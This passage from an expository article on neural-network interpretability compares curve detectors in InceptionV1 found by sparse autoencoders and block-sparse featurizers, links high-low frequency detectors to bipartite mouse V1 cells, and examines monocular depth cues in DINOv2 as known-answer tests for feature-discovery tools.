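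Gorton then tested the SAE's features on the synthetic curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations in the gaps, which no single neuron had responded to.

The matches are a success for the SAE, which had no information about curves but still recovered a family that other researchers had characterised by different means. The new detectors are harder to judge. The network might represent the missing orientations with combinations of neurons, as the theory of superposition would suggest, or the SAE might have divided a continuous range of orientations more finely than the neurons do.

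Gorton also examined neuron 359, one of the double curve detectors. The SAE decomposed it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with heavier sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the single-curve features grew.

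This is what we would expect if neuron 359 mixes two separate features. But a heavier penalty would favour the split even if later layers use the neuron as a detector of both curves, because a dictionary with a separate direction for each curve needs only one coefficient at a time. To settle the question, we would need to look at how those layers use the neuron.

Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and says that it does not "aim to defend this in a systematic way". It gives examples but no overall rate at which SAE features matched the known neurons. Gorton later trained SAEs on all the branches of mixed3b together and found that many features were spread across several branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch. An SAE trained on one branch will therefore miss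 part of what the layer represents, though this probably affects curve detectors less than most features.

### Features as blocks of directions

A simple model shows how an SAE could produce extra curve detectors. Suppose the network represents a curve's orientation θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. An SAE that uses one direction at a time approximates each point with the nearest direction in its dictionary. With eight evenly spaced directions, an orientation can lie up to 22.5° from the nearest one, where the reconstruction misses sin² 22.5°, or about 15%, of the squared length. With 16 directions, the worst case falls to about 4%. Adding more directions always reduces this error, so the number of curve detectors depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, even though the network has only one circle.

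Fel and colleagues argue that this is what happened in InceptionV1. Their alternative, the block-sparse featurizer, is a feature-discovery tool that sorts the dictionary's directions into blocks of b directions each:

x ≈ Σ_g (z_g1 d_g1 + … + z_gb d_gb)

For each input, the tool computes the norm of every block's coefficients, √(z_g1² + … + z_gb²). Two of the three versions that Fel and colleagues built keep a fixed number of blocks with the largest norms and set the rest to zero. The third shrinks every norm by a threshold, which removes the blocks with the smallest norms.

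In the circle example, one block of two directions is enough. Its coefficients are cos θ and sin θ, and its norm is 1 at every orientation. The norm shows that a curve is present, and the coefficients show which way it faces. The complex-cell model in the previous section uses the same kind of norm but discards the coefficients. Block coefficients must be allowed to be negative, because two non-negative coefficients could cover only a quarter of the circle.

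As in independent subspace analysis, no single direction in a block has a special role. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to a block's contributions and use the resulting axes to display what the block represents.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on planted features. They placed 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight segments and half curved forms such as circles, spheres and helices, and added four together at a time. For each factor, they found the block whose activity best predicted the factor's presence and calculated R², the share of the factor's variance that this block reconstructed. The block-sparse versions scored 0.93 to 0.97, while the SAE scored 0.53. A calculation using the true subspaces reached 0.99, so the block-sparse versions were close to the ceiling. Two other recent tools with multi-dimensional features scored 0.71 and 0.38, and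 rose to 0.85 and 0.88 after the researchers modified them to follow the block-sparse approach more closely.

The test favours blocks in two ways. The artificial activations are sums of a few low-dimensional factors, which is what a block-sparse featurizer assumes. The score also counts only as many SAE directions as the factor occupies, so if an SAE covers a circle with eight directions, only the best two count. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the block-sparse work, explains that no single SAE feature covers a whole curved manifold (a smooth curve or surface in activation space), but a group of features can reconstruct one. The SAE's low score therefore reflects how badly it fragments each factor and doesn't show that the information is missing from its dictionary.

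The true factors behind real activations are unknown, so Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each tool needs to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions at once. For example, naming 2 active blocks out of 100 takes about 12.3 bits. If each block has two directions, naming the same 4 directions individually out of 200 takes about 25.9 bits. When the count also included the coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary, their main version, with blocks of two to four directions, gave the shortest descriptions of activations in DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. Individual blocks in DINOv3 also follow physical properties such as a scene's lighting. The shorter descriptions are a reason to prefer blocks for summarizing activations, but they don't establish that the network computes with blocks.

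### One block for all orientations

Fel and colleagues began their tests on real networks with InceptionV1's curves, a setting "whose answer is known in advance". They trained a featurizer with blocks of 16 directions, far more than a circle needs, and showed the network synthetic curves at every orientation. A single block stayed active throughout. On a radial plot, the neurons and SAE features form separate petals, while this block covers the full circle.

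As the curve turns through 360°, the block's contribution m(θ) traces a closed loop. Fel and colleagues decomposed the loop into Fourier modes:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σ_ω (u_ω cos ωθ + v_ω sin ωθ)

The first mode (ω = 1) accounts for 59% of the variance and distinguishes all orientations. The second accounts for 18% and repeats every 180°, so it does not distinguish a curve from one facing the opposite way. The third accounts for 12% and repeats every 120°.

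The second mode could explain why some curve neurons respond equally to opposite orientations. It might also explain the weak "echoes" that Cammarata and colleagues saw 180° from the main response in curve detectors in the layers before mixed3b. For instance, a neuron whose input is cos θ + 2 cos 2θ receives 3 at its preferred orientation, −2 at 90° and 1 at 180°, which gives a strong peak and a weaker one opposite.

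Fourier modes can describe any response on a circle, including noise, so Fel and colleagues ran a null test. They kept only the first mode of the block's input, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same trained block. The second and third modes then each held about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the network's raw response to curves, where the first three modes held 44, 26 and 17%. The higher modes therefore come from the network, although the block gives relatively more weight to the first mode.

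This null test rules out noise, but it doesn't rule out the older account, because separate detectors with bump-shaped tuning curves also produce higher modes. If every detector has a Gaussian tuning curve with standard deviation σ in radians, mode ω has power proportional to exp(−σ²ω²). For σ = 25°, the first three modes hold about 54, 30 and 12% of the variance. Ten overlapping detectors and a single continuous loop can thus be two descriptions of the same activity.

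Fel and colleagues also claim that the many SAE features are an artefact of the tool, not a property of the network. To support this fully, they would need evidence that later layers use orientation as one continuous quantity, but they describe their analysis of curves as purely statistical. They did change a network's behaviour through its blocks, but in SDXL, an image generator, where moving within a "pretzel" block changed the pretzel in the picture. The weights that Olah and colleagues examined connect individual curve neurons, and nothing in the newer work contradicts that circuit.

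### An answer that changed twice

Researchers have changed what they count as a curve feature in InceptionV1, from each of ten neurons in 2020 to a larger set of SAE features in 2024 and one continuous manifold in 2026. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) had already described curve orientation as a continuous variable. It called orientation a tuning dimension of the curve neurons, meaning a property of the stimulus along which their activations change.

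Suppose a team in 2020 had turned this case into a benchmark, awarding one point for each of the ten neurons that had a matching feature in a tool's output. An SAE like Gorton's might have done well, although a rule against unmatched curve features would have penalised the detectors that filled the gaps. The block found by Fel and colleagues would have scored close to zero, even with a careful comparison of tuning curves, because its norm doesn't single out one orientation. A benchmark that required a single block would have had the opposite flaw and failed the SAE.

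A better score would measure whether someone can read a curve's orientation from the features that the tool associates with curves, and whether those features stay inactive when there are no curves. Neurons, SAE features and blocks could all pass. Since this test accepts more forms of answer, a team could compensate with stricter requirements for the content, such as a maximum error in degrees.

The known answer also came mainly from studying InceptionV1. Vision science contributed the methods, including synthetic stimuli and tuning curves. Olah and colleagues thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for pressing them in 2019 about not using tuning curves. Findings from monkeys made curve detectors plausible, but the number of neurons, their preferred orientations and the gaps between them came from measurements of the network. The tests by Gorton and by Fel and colleagues therefore did not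 need the transfer assumption.

However, the answer is less independent of the tools it tests than a finding about people or animals would be, because it came from earlier interpretability research. The research groups also overlap, since Nick Cammarata is an author of both *Curve Detectors* and the block-sparse study, and Gorton thanks Olah for discussions and feedback.

Fel and colleagues make one prediction that would use such a finding. They expect deeper layers to contain a richer code for contours, like the one in V4, that combines the curvature of a boundary with its position on the object. Researchers could test this by showing the network Pasupathy and Connor's 366 shapes and looking for the kind of response their tuning equation describes.

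## High-low frequency detectors: found in a network, then in the mouse

Physiologists described cells tuned to edges and curves long before anyone looked for them in image networks, but high-low frequency detectors were found in a network first. These neurons respond when one side of their receptive field contains fine texture and the other a coarse, smooth pattern. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer of InceptionV1 just before the one with the ten curve neurons, and called them "not a feature that we would have expected a priori". Five years later, neuroscientists reported cells with similarly divided receptive fields in the visual cortex of mice.

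### Evidence from InceptionV1

Schubert and colleagues raised the concern that their own approach, studying a network neuron by neuron, might work only for features that people already find intuitive. They offered high-low frequency detectors as a counterexample. They had come across these detectors while cataloguing InceptionV1's early layers by hand, without an SAE.

Feature visualisation produced images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. For one neuron, the researchers also generated several images while rewarding differences between them. All of these images showed the contrast in frequency. If the neuron had also responded to something unrelated, one of them would probably have shown it.

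The photographs that most activated this neuron often showed a sharp, textured object, such as a hummingbird's feathered head, against a blurred background. Others showed the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. A change in frequency can activate high-low frequency detectors even where no object ends, so Schubert and colleagues distinguish them from boundary detectors.

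They then drew artificial images with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full 360°. As with curves, rotating the image by 180° changes it, because the two sides swap.

### How the network builds and uses the detectors

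A detector like this could get its orientation by combining inputs that are already oriented, or by arranging unoriented inputs side by side. The weights mostly support the second explanation. The strongest inputs to every detector came from the same two groups of neurons in the layer below, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of weights with a few simpler components. For one detector, the approximation is

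w(c, p) ≈ h_c S_H(p) + l_c S_L(p)

Here w(c, p) is the weight from lower neuron c at position p. The nonnegative numbers h_c and l_c give neuron c's share in the fine-texture and coarse-texture groups. S_H and S_L map where each group excites or inhibits the detector. All the detectors share the same two groups, but each has its own maps.

Suppose S_H is 1 on the left and −1 on the right, S_L is the reverse, and each group responds with strength 1 wherever its kind of texture appears. Fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right give 1 + 1 = 2. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0. The mirror image of the preferred pattern gives −2, which the network sets to zero. The detector therefore does not respond to uniform texture, and it responds to a transition in one direction only.

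When Schubert and colleagues showed the network single-frequency patterns, each group's response depended on the frequency and hardly at all on the pattern's angle. InceptionV1 passes the signals between these two layers through a narrow intermediate step, which might itself encourage a clean split into two components, but the researchers found similar components in networks without this step.

In the next layer, the detectors mainly help find object boundaries. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest overall connections to the detectors, eight detect boundaries of some kind. These neurons often respond regardless of which side has the finer texture. They also have negative weights, so a frequency transition inhibits them where the object's surface should continue unbroken.

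Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In these networks and in InceptionV1, the detectors appeared between 29 and 33% of the way through the layers. A version of AlexNet trained on a very different set of images had candidate detectors for three orientations. These are all convolutional networks, so the recurrence could be partly due to their shared design. Schubert and colleagues suggested that frequency detection might be common in natural vision too. They cited photographers' interest in background blur and the effects of blur in virtual reality, but no known type of cell.

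### Inception loops

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) used an inception loop, which alternates between recording from an animal and experimenting on a model of its neurons. On the first day, awake mice viewed 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded calcium signals from thousands of V1 cells. Overnight, the team trained four small convolutional networks to predict each cell's responses, then used their averaged predictions to synthesise new images for selected cells. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded from the same cells.

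A cell's response varies even when the same picture is shown again, so no model can predict it perfectly. To account for this, the team divided the correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the maximum correlation that the cell's variability allows. If that maximum is 0.60 and the model reaches 0.45, the normalised correlation is 0.75. The median normalised correlation over 33,714 cells from 14 mice was 0.71.

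For each selected cell, the team first synthesised the image that produced the highest predicted response. They then looked for twenty images that differed as much as possible from one another but still produced at least 85% of that response. They did this by minimising

L = (1/n) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r*, 0) − λ min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the response to the best image, and n = 20. An image that reaches 80% of the best response adds a penalty of 0.05 to the sum, and one that reaches 90% adds nothing. The second term rewards distance, in pixel values, between the two most similar images. Using the average distance instead could have produced a few tight clusters of near-duplicates. For each cell, the team kept the set made with the largest λ that still satisfied the 85% requirement.

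The twenty images show the cell's invariances, which are the changes to an image that have little effect on its response. Most earlier experiments used stimuli that researchers had chosen in advance, such as gratings or faces, so they could reveal only the invariances those stimuli tested. This loss function, by contrast, does not specify texture, frequency or a receptive field with two parts.

### Simulated cells as a known-answer test

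A procedure with this much freedom could produce patterns that have nothing to do with the cell. Ding and colleagues therefore tested it on 60 simulated simple cells and 60 simulated complex cells with known invariances. They built the cells from Gabor functions, with sizes and frequencies chosen to resemble those of mouse neurons. They computed each cell's response to 5,000 photographs and added random noise to imitate a real recording. They then trained a predictive network with the same architecture as the one for mouse neurons and synthesised images in the same way.

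The method gave the expected results. The twenty images for a simple cell all showed a striped patch with the same orientation, frequency and phase. For a complex cell, the orientation and frequency stayed the same across images, but the phase varied.

The team also used the two cell types to calibrate a diversity index:

D = (d − d_simple) / (d_complex − d_simple)

Here d is the average distance between a cell's images, and the other two values are the distances for ideal simple and complex cells without noise. An ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. The mouse neurons' scores spread continuously over this range.

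This is a known-answer test that used simulated cells based on physiology, rather than features the researchers invented to suit their method. It covered the whole procedure, including the noise, the fitted network and the image synthesis. If the convolutional network or the optimiser tended to impose a two-part structure on every cell, the simulated cells should have shown it too.

The simulated cells in the control were all simple or complex, so it could not show how accurately the method would recover a cell of another type. Real neurons are also more complicated than either model. For these reasons, the team still needed to show the images to the mice.

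### What the mouse cells respond to

Some mouse neurons behaved like simple cells, and a small subset behaved like complex cells. Others responded to almost any crop of a particular texture. Many had a two-part receptive field, which Ding and colleagues call bipartite. One part responded to different crops of a texture, while the other required a fixed pattern.

In live mice, the varied images evoked 75% of the response to the best image, averaged over 500 cells in eight mice. The model had predicted 85%, so the cells were somewhat less tolerant than predicted. Two sets of control images were closer to the best image in pixel values but evoked much weaker responses than the varied images did. Random alterations of the best image evoked only 55% of the response to the varied images, and patches of photographs evoked 63%, which shows that the cells tolerated particular kinds of change rather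 than any small change.

Mice have poor eyesight, so the varied images might have looked the same to them. To check this, the team trained a classifier to distinguish between two of a cell's images using the activity of the whole recorded population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Showing the images to the animals is a stricter test than predicting responses to photographs. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to synthesise images meant to control the firing of monkey neurons.

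To test the two-part description directly, Ding and colleagues wrote each image as

I = m_V T + m_F I*

where T is a random crop of a synthesised texture, I* is the cell's best image, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts. These images evoked 86% of the response to the original varied images. When the texture filled the entire receptive field, the figure was only 31%. The cells needed both parts, though not equally: removing the fixed part from the best image left 74% of the response, and removing the variable part left 33%.

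The team also considered whether a blend of simple and complex behaviour could explain the results. A model that overlaid a fixed pattern and a texture across the whole receptive field described the cells less well, and so did a model in which both parts tolerated shifts. Electrode recordings gave similar results to the calcium imaging. In most of the mice, the cells the team chose for the live tests had above-average tolerance, but randomly selected, well-predicted cells from other mice gave consistent results.

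The link to frequency came from further analysis with the model. In about 77% of cells, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, while about 5% showed the opposite. In photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines, the boundary between the two parts followed the bird's outline more closely in crops that produced strong activation than in random crops.

They then replaced the bird and its background with gratings. For 99.1% of cells, the best image contained a boundary, whereas most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating. The 99.1% is less extreme than it looks, because three of the four kinds of image in the set had boundaries. The preference for frequency differences was also fairly weak in photographs, where the median correlation between detail and predicted response was 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part.

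### Comparing the mouse cells with the network's detectors

Ding and colleagues discuss the network only briefly, writing that the differences between the two parts of the receptive field closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and that this "may be a common feature" of how brains and artificial networks detect boundaries. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) had made stronger claims a year earlier in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, a preprint of the same study. They called the resemblance "striking" and suggested in the abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The published paper dropped the claim about universal representations. It reports no experiment on an image-classification network, so the parallel rests on comparing descriptions of the two systems.

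The descriptions agree best on frequency, since most of the mouse cells and all fifteen network neurons prefer finer detail on one side. They may differ on which sides tolerate shifts in the pattern. In the mouse, the coarse side requires a particular pattern, and replacing it with random patches of photographs cut the response to 55%. In InceptionV1, both sides draw on neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in general, which suggests that both might tolerate shifts, but Schubert and colleagues did not measure this. Researchers could settle the question by synthesising twenty varied images for each of the fifteen neurons and checking which side changes.

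The proposed roles also differ slightly. Ding and colleagues think the mouse cells may themselves detect object boundaries, whereas InceptionV1's detectors are one of several inputs to boundary detectors in the next layer, along with edges and colour contrast.

The mechanism is also much less clear in the mouse. Ding and colleagues analysed MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from mouse visual cortex with an electron-microscope map of its connections. Cells that received signals scored on average 0.16 higher on the diversity index than the cells that sent them, compared with a difference of 0.14 for pairs of cells that ran close together without connecting. The effect is small, is based on 19 sending cells, and concerns tolerance in general. The team would need to trace several inputs to the same cell to learn how a bipartite receptive field arises.

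There is good evidence that the resemblance does not come from the predictive model, even though that model is itself a convolutional network. The team trained it on mouse responses, not on image classification, so it could not have inherited the detectors from a classifier. The same kind of model, applied to the simulated cells, produced almost no difference in frequency between the two parts. A different model architecture also produced similar images for the mouse cells.

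Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says in the University of Göttingen's *How mice see* (2026) that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings from live mice support this. They also partly support the frequency difference, since the images that activated the real cells contained it. The preference for object boundaries has weaker support, because the team tested it only in the model.

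Whether the result applies to people is even less certain. Ding and colleagues studied only mice and acknowledge that primate V1 is organised differently in important ways. They mention a 1986 finding that people often see the region with the higher spatial frequency as the object and the other as the background. That finding is about perception and doesn't establish that people have bipartite cells.

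Cells that seem suited to a perceptual task may not explain how people perform it. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* examined how people judge the orientation of a boundary between areas of different contrast. Some cells in early visual cortex seem well suited to this task. If people relied on them, the areas near the boundary should have mattered most, but people gave equal weight to the whole image.

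### Features with no biological counterpart

In January 2021, a team comparing InceptionV1 with the textbook account of V1 would have found no match for high-low frequency detectors. If the team had treated that account as complete, it would have marked correct descriptions of fifteen neurons as errors.

Ding and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason why biologists might have missed such cells. Of the 41 million photograph patches they searched, only 0.006% produced a predicted response as strong as their synthesised images did. Simple gratings, the other common stimulus, have the same frequency everywhere, so they cannot reveal a preference for a change in frequency.

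Vision scientists already knew of related cells. *Behavioral techniques for controlling visual stimuli to modulate visual processing* describes studies in which some monkey V1 cells responded to second-order patterns, which are formed by changes in properties such as contrast, orientation or scale rather than in brightness alone. The proportion of such cells varied between studies.

*Encoding and estimation of first- and second-order binocular disparity in natural images* describes the usual model of second-order vision. Small filters respond to local detail, a rectifying step transforms their outputs, and a larger filter combines the results across space. The circuit in InceptionV1 is similar. Texture neurons feed a detector that adds their activity on one side and subtracts it on the other. A specialist in second-order vision might have been less surprised by the detectors than Schubert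 and colleagues were. So whether a feature counts as missing from biology depends partly on who compiles the list and how close a match they require.

Researchers who score tools against an incomplete list can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose a network has 40 features, and biologists have described counterparts for 20 of them. If every unmatched feature counts as an error, a tool that finds all 40 scores 50%, while a tool that finds only the 20 with counterparts scores 100%. A fairer test would count how many of those 20 each tool finds. Both tools would then score 100%, and researchers would have to judge the remaining features by other means.

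The tuning curves and weights of InceptionV1 had already established what the fifteen high-low frequency detectors do, and that evidence would still hold if Ding and colleagues had found nothing similar in the mouse. Their later match also does not show that other unfamiliar features are real, since some may be artefacts of the tool that proposed them. Researchers need to test each of these other features on the network itself.

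## Monocular depth cues in DINOv2

People can judge distance in a photograph using cues that vision scientists identified long ago, such as perspective and shadow. These cues suit a known-answer test because they predict several kinds of feature at once. If a network works out depth as people do, a feature-discovery tool might find features for each cue.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to find three families of depth features in DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from 142 million images without labels. They consider these families consistent with classical visual neuroscience. DINOv2's training included no depth measurements, but its activations contain a good deal of information about depth. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on these activations to estimate depth in indoor photographs, and its estimates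 were within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 88% of pixels.

### The cues in a flat picture

Seven cues appear in many accounts of how people judge depth from a single image:

- Occlusion: an object that partly hides another is nearer.
- Relative size: if two objects are equally large in reality, the one with the smaller image is farther away.
- Height in the field: objects resting on the ground are farther away the closer their bases are to the horizon.
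- Perspective: parallel lines that recede from the viewer converge toward a vanishing point.
- Texture gradient: the texture of a surface looks finer and more compressed with distance. On flat ground, doubling the distance to a paving stone halves the width of its image and quarters the height.
- Shading and shadow: the way light falls across a surface indicates its shape, and a cast shadow helps to locate the object that casts it.
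- Blur: objects in front of or behind the plane of focus look less sharp.

The psychologists James Cutting and Peter Vishton listed nine sources of information about depth in their influential 1995 chapter *Perceiving Layout and Knowing Distances*. A still picture can supply five of them: occlusion, relative size, relative density, height in the visual field, and aerial perspective, which is the haze that makes distant hills look pale. The other four depend on movement, having two eyes, or the eye's focusing. Cutting and Vishton did not list linear perspective or texture gradients separately because they regarded both as combinations of simpler sources such as size and density.

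They also compared how well each source works at different distances. They divided the space around a person into personal space (within about two metres), action space (out to about thirty metres) and vista space (everything beyond). Occlusion works in all three but shows only which object is in front. Height in the field is most useful at moderate distances. For a person whose eyes are 1.6 metres above flat ground, the base of an object is 17.7° below the horizon at 5 metres and 9.1° below at 10 metres. Between 50 and 100 metres, the angle changes only from 1.8° to 0.9°.

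Specialists therefore differ over what counts as a single cue, which complicates a known-answer test. If a tool returns one feature that responds to both converging lines and shrinking texture, someone using the list of seven might count it as an error for mixing two cues, while someone who follows Cutting and Vishton might expect one feature to respond to both.

### How experiments isolate a cue

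Ordinary scenes contain many depth cues that agree, so watching people judge depth in photographs does not reveal which cues they use. Bruno and Cutting (1988), in *Minimodularity and the Perception of Layout*, avoided this problem by using artificial displays in which they could switch four cues on or off independently, giving 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The cues were relative size, height, occlusion and motion parallax (the way near objects shift more than far ones when the viewer moves).

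They used the judgments to compare several models of how people combine cues, and the results favoured a model in which people add the cues up. For example, if relative size alone adds 2 units of apparent depth and occlusion alone adds 1, the two together should give 3 units if people add the cues, but only 2 if they select the single best one.

Another method puts two cues in conflict, for example by placing the nearer object higher in the picture, and records which one the person's judgment follows. Both methods measure how a cue affects a person's judgment. They do not show that the brain has a separate group of cells for each cue, so they do not strictly predict that a network will have a separate feature for each.

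### What DepthCues measures

Danier and colleagues built DepthCues to find out whether large image networks develop an understanding of the cues people use. It has one task for each of six cues:

- For occlusion, the probe must determine whether another object partly hides a given one.
- For size, it must determine which of two objects is larger in reality.
- For elevation, their name for height in the field, it must locate the horizon, even when buildings or trees hide it.
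- For perspective, it must locate the main vanishing point.
- For light and shadow, it must determine whether a given shadow belongs to a given object.
- For texture gradient, it must determine which of two patches on a textured surface is nearer.

To test a network, they freeze it and train a small probe on its activations. They average the activations over the object's area for a task about one object, and subtract one region's average from the other's for a task about two regions. A two-layer probe then predicts the answer from that average or difference. Finding the horizon or the vanishing point requires the whole image, so they use a probe that can weigh information from every patch. They try four layers of each network, keep the one that does best on validation images, and report the average of five training runs.

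Four of the tasks are balanced two-way choices, so guessing gives 50%. The other two have no simple chance level. A horizon estimate counts as correct if its error is below 10% of the image's height, and a vanishing-point estimate if it falls within a fixed distance of the true point, so a probe that always predicts a typical position will sometimes succeed. For a rough comparison, the lowest scores among the 20 networks that Danier and colleagues tested were 28% for the horizon and 47% for the vanishing point. The researchers scored 95% when they tried a sample of all six tasks themselves.

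DINOv2 scored 95% on perspective, 84% on size, 84% on light and shadow, 80% on occlusion, 80% on texture gradient, and 79% on elevation. Its average was the second highest, behind Depth Anything V2, a depth-estimation network that started from DINOv2.

These scores are good evidence that DINOv2's activations contain information relevant to all six cues. But most of the tasks test what a viewer needs to use a cue, not the use of the cue to judge depth. Locating the horizon helps a viewer judge distance from height in the visual field, and knowing that a van is larger than a car helps a viewer judge distance from size. Only the texture-gradient task requires judging which of two things is nearer.

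The type of probe also matters. On the light-and-shadow task, a linear probe performed close to chance, but a two-layer probe reached 84%. For example, if one number in the activations represents horizontal position, the values for an object and its own shadow would differ by about 0, while those for a mismatched pair might differ by +3 or −3. No single cut-off separates 0 from both +3 and −3, so a linear classifier would fail even though the activations contain the information.

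### The texture-gradient exception

Danier and colleagues write that DINOv2 has developed features that help with monocular depth cues "except texture-grad". But in their appendix, DINOv2 scores 80.3% on the texture-grad task, well above the 50% expected from guessing and slightly above its score for occlusion.

The two statements are compatible if the exception refers to DINOv2's rank among networks. DINOv2 ranked first on size, second on elevation, occlusion, and light and shadow, and fourth on perspective, but tenth of 20 on texture gradient. CroCo, a network trained to reconstruct parts of a scene from another viewpoint, scored highest on texture gradient, at 92.4%. Danier and colleagues suggest that such training rewards attention to fine surface detail.

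Other cues don't easily explain the 80.3% score either. For this task, the researchers photographed a textured flat plane with a virtual camera from 30° to 60° above, and flipped the images at random so that the higher patch would not always be the farther one. A known-answer test can therefore include texture gradient among the cues that researchers can read from DINOv2. The information was clearest in the sixth of the model's twelve layers, but a probe on the last layer still scored 78.9%.

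### From having the information to using it

Danier and colleagues found that networks with higher DepthCues scores tended to support better depth estimates. This suggests a link between the cues and depth estimation, but the networks also differ in many other ways, including architecture and training data.

They also fine-tuned DINOv2 on the six tasks and then trained a new linear depth probe. The last layer's texture-gradient score rose by 9.4 points, but the accuracy of depth estimates for indoor scenes fell from 87.8% to 87.1%. Accuracy rose to 88.5% only when the probe received both the fine-tuned model's activations and the original ones. Pairing the original activations with random noise instead brought no gain, so the small improvement came from the extra information about cues.

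Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, object that DepthCues does not isolate its cues. They labelled 100 of its images by hand and found that occlusion, height, relative size and perspective each appeared in 60 to 80% of them. A probe for one of these cues might therefore rely partly on another.

Their own dataset starts from an ambiguous view of five objects that are identical except that one is either larger and farther away or smaller and nearer, so that it looks the same size as the others and seems to be at the same depth. They then add one cue at a time. Raising the camera adds height in the visual field, moving it sideways makes one object hide another, and a directional light makes near objects cast shadows on far ones.

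Liu and colleagues showed these images to twelve vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about pictures. The models had to state whether the odd object was nearer or farther than the others. They scored between 47 and 56%, and none was above chance. Depth Anything V2 did better on the same images. This suggests that not all networks with activations like DINOv2's fail at the task, although Depth Anything V2 was also trained to estimate depth. The vision-language models may have failed partly because of how they handle language, since the question's wording strongly affected their results. The twelve models included GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are well behind the best models of late 2026.

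Researchers have also adapted cue conflict to vision-language models. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes rendered scenes and photographs in which apparent size or vertical position agrees with or contradicts the true depth order. A model that relies on vertical position should make more errors when the nearer object is higher in the picture. *CueClash* (2026) extends the method to other spatial relations. It links a bias toward vertical position to the way people judge distance using an object's angle below eye level.

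In *Cue3D*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven systems that build a three-dimensional model of an object from one picture. They rendered each object with various textures, with and without lighting. When the shading was intact, several systems did almost as well with random patterns or flat grey as with the original texture. Removing the shading made the results noticeably worse. These systems use shading, but they learned from three-dimensional data, so the finding may not apply to DINOv2.

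A network that uses the same depth cues as people may still weigh them differently. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) points out that the usual measures of depth estimation compare a model's output with physical reality, so they do not test whether the model makes the same systematic errors as people. For DINOv2, there is good evidence for the weak form of the transfer assumption, that information about the cues is present, but much less for the stronger form, that the network combines them into an estimate of depth as people do.

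### A dictionary of 32,000 directions

Fel and colleagues used a version of DINOv2 that represents each image with 261 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. Of these tokens, 256 represent image patches, one summarises the image, and four are "registers", extra tokens meant for global processing. The SAE has 32,000 directions, 8 of which are active for each token.

Fel and colleagues required every direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations, to make the dictionary more consistent between training runs. They approximated the real activations with 128,000 cluster centres computed from 1.4 million photographs. The resulting dictionary accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

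To find the features relevant to depth, they used a linear depth probe. Such a probe estimates depth as the dot product of an activation x with a learned vector w. Leaving out constant terms, replacing x with its SAE reconstruction gives

depth estimate ≈ w · Σ fᵢdᵢ = Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ)

Each feature therefore contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ). Fel and colleagues define a feature's importance as the average of fᵢ over all tokens, multiplied by w · dᵢ. For a linear probe, deleting the feature would change the depth estimate by this amount on average.

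This measure is sensible, but it favours features that are active often. Suppose w · dᵢ = 2 for two features. The first is active at strength 1 on every token, so its importance is 2, even though it can't help distinguish near from far because it adds the same amount everywhere. The second is active at strength 5 on only 1% of tokens. It adds 10 to the estimate on those tokens, but its importance is just 0.1. Rare features that matter a lot in particular scenes could therefore rank low.

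The ranking measures how important each feature is to a probe that the researchers added, because DINOv2 has no depth output of its own. It does not show how the network itself uses these features.

### Three families of depth features

Fel and colleagues then changed the input images in five ways and recorded how the most important depth features responded:

- local median blurring, intended to suppress shadows
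- global blur, to remove fine detail
- high-pass filtering, which keeps rapid changes in brightness and removes gradual ones, to emphasise geometric patterns
- soft edge enhancement, to retain contours
- geometric warping, to distort perspective

Each feature thus had a profile of sensitivities to the five manipulations. The researchers plotted these profiles with UMAP, which arranges high-dimensional data on a flat map so that similar items lie close together. They saw three clusters and named each one based on its profiles and most representative images.

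The projective-geometry family, which responds to perspective lines and converging structures, was sensitive to warping and high-pass filtering. The shadow family, which responds to soft gradients of light and cast shadows, was sensitive mainly to median blurring. The local frequency transition family, which responds to abrupt changes in texture or fine detail, was sensitive to global and median blurring.

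The table compares these families with the seven cues and the DepthCues results. Guessing would score 50% on every task except the horizon and vanishing-point tasks.

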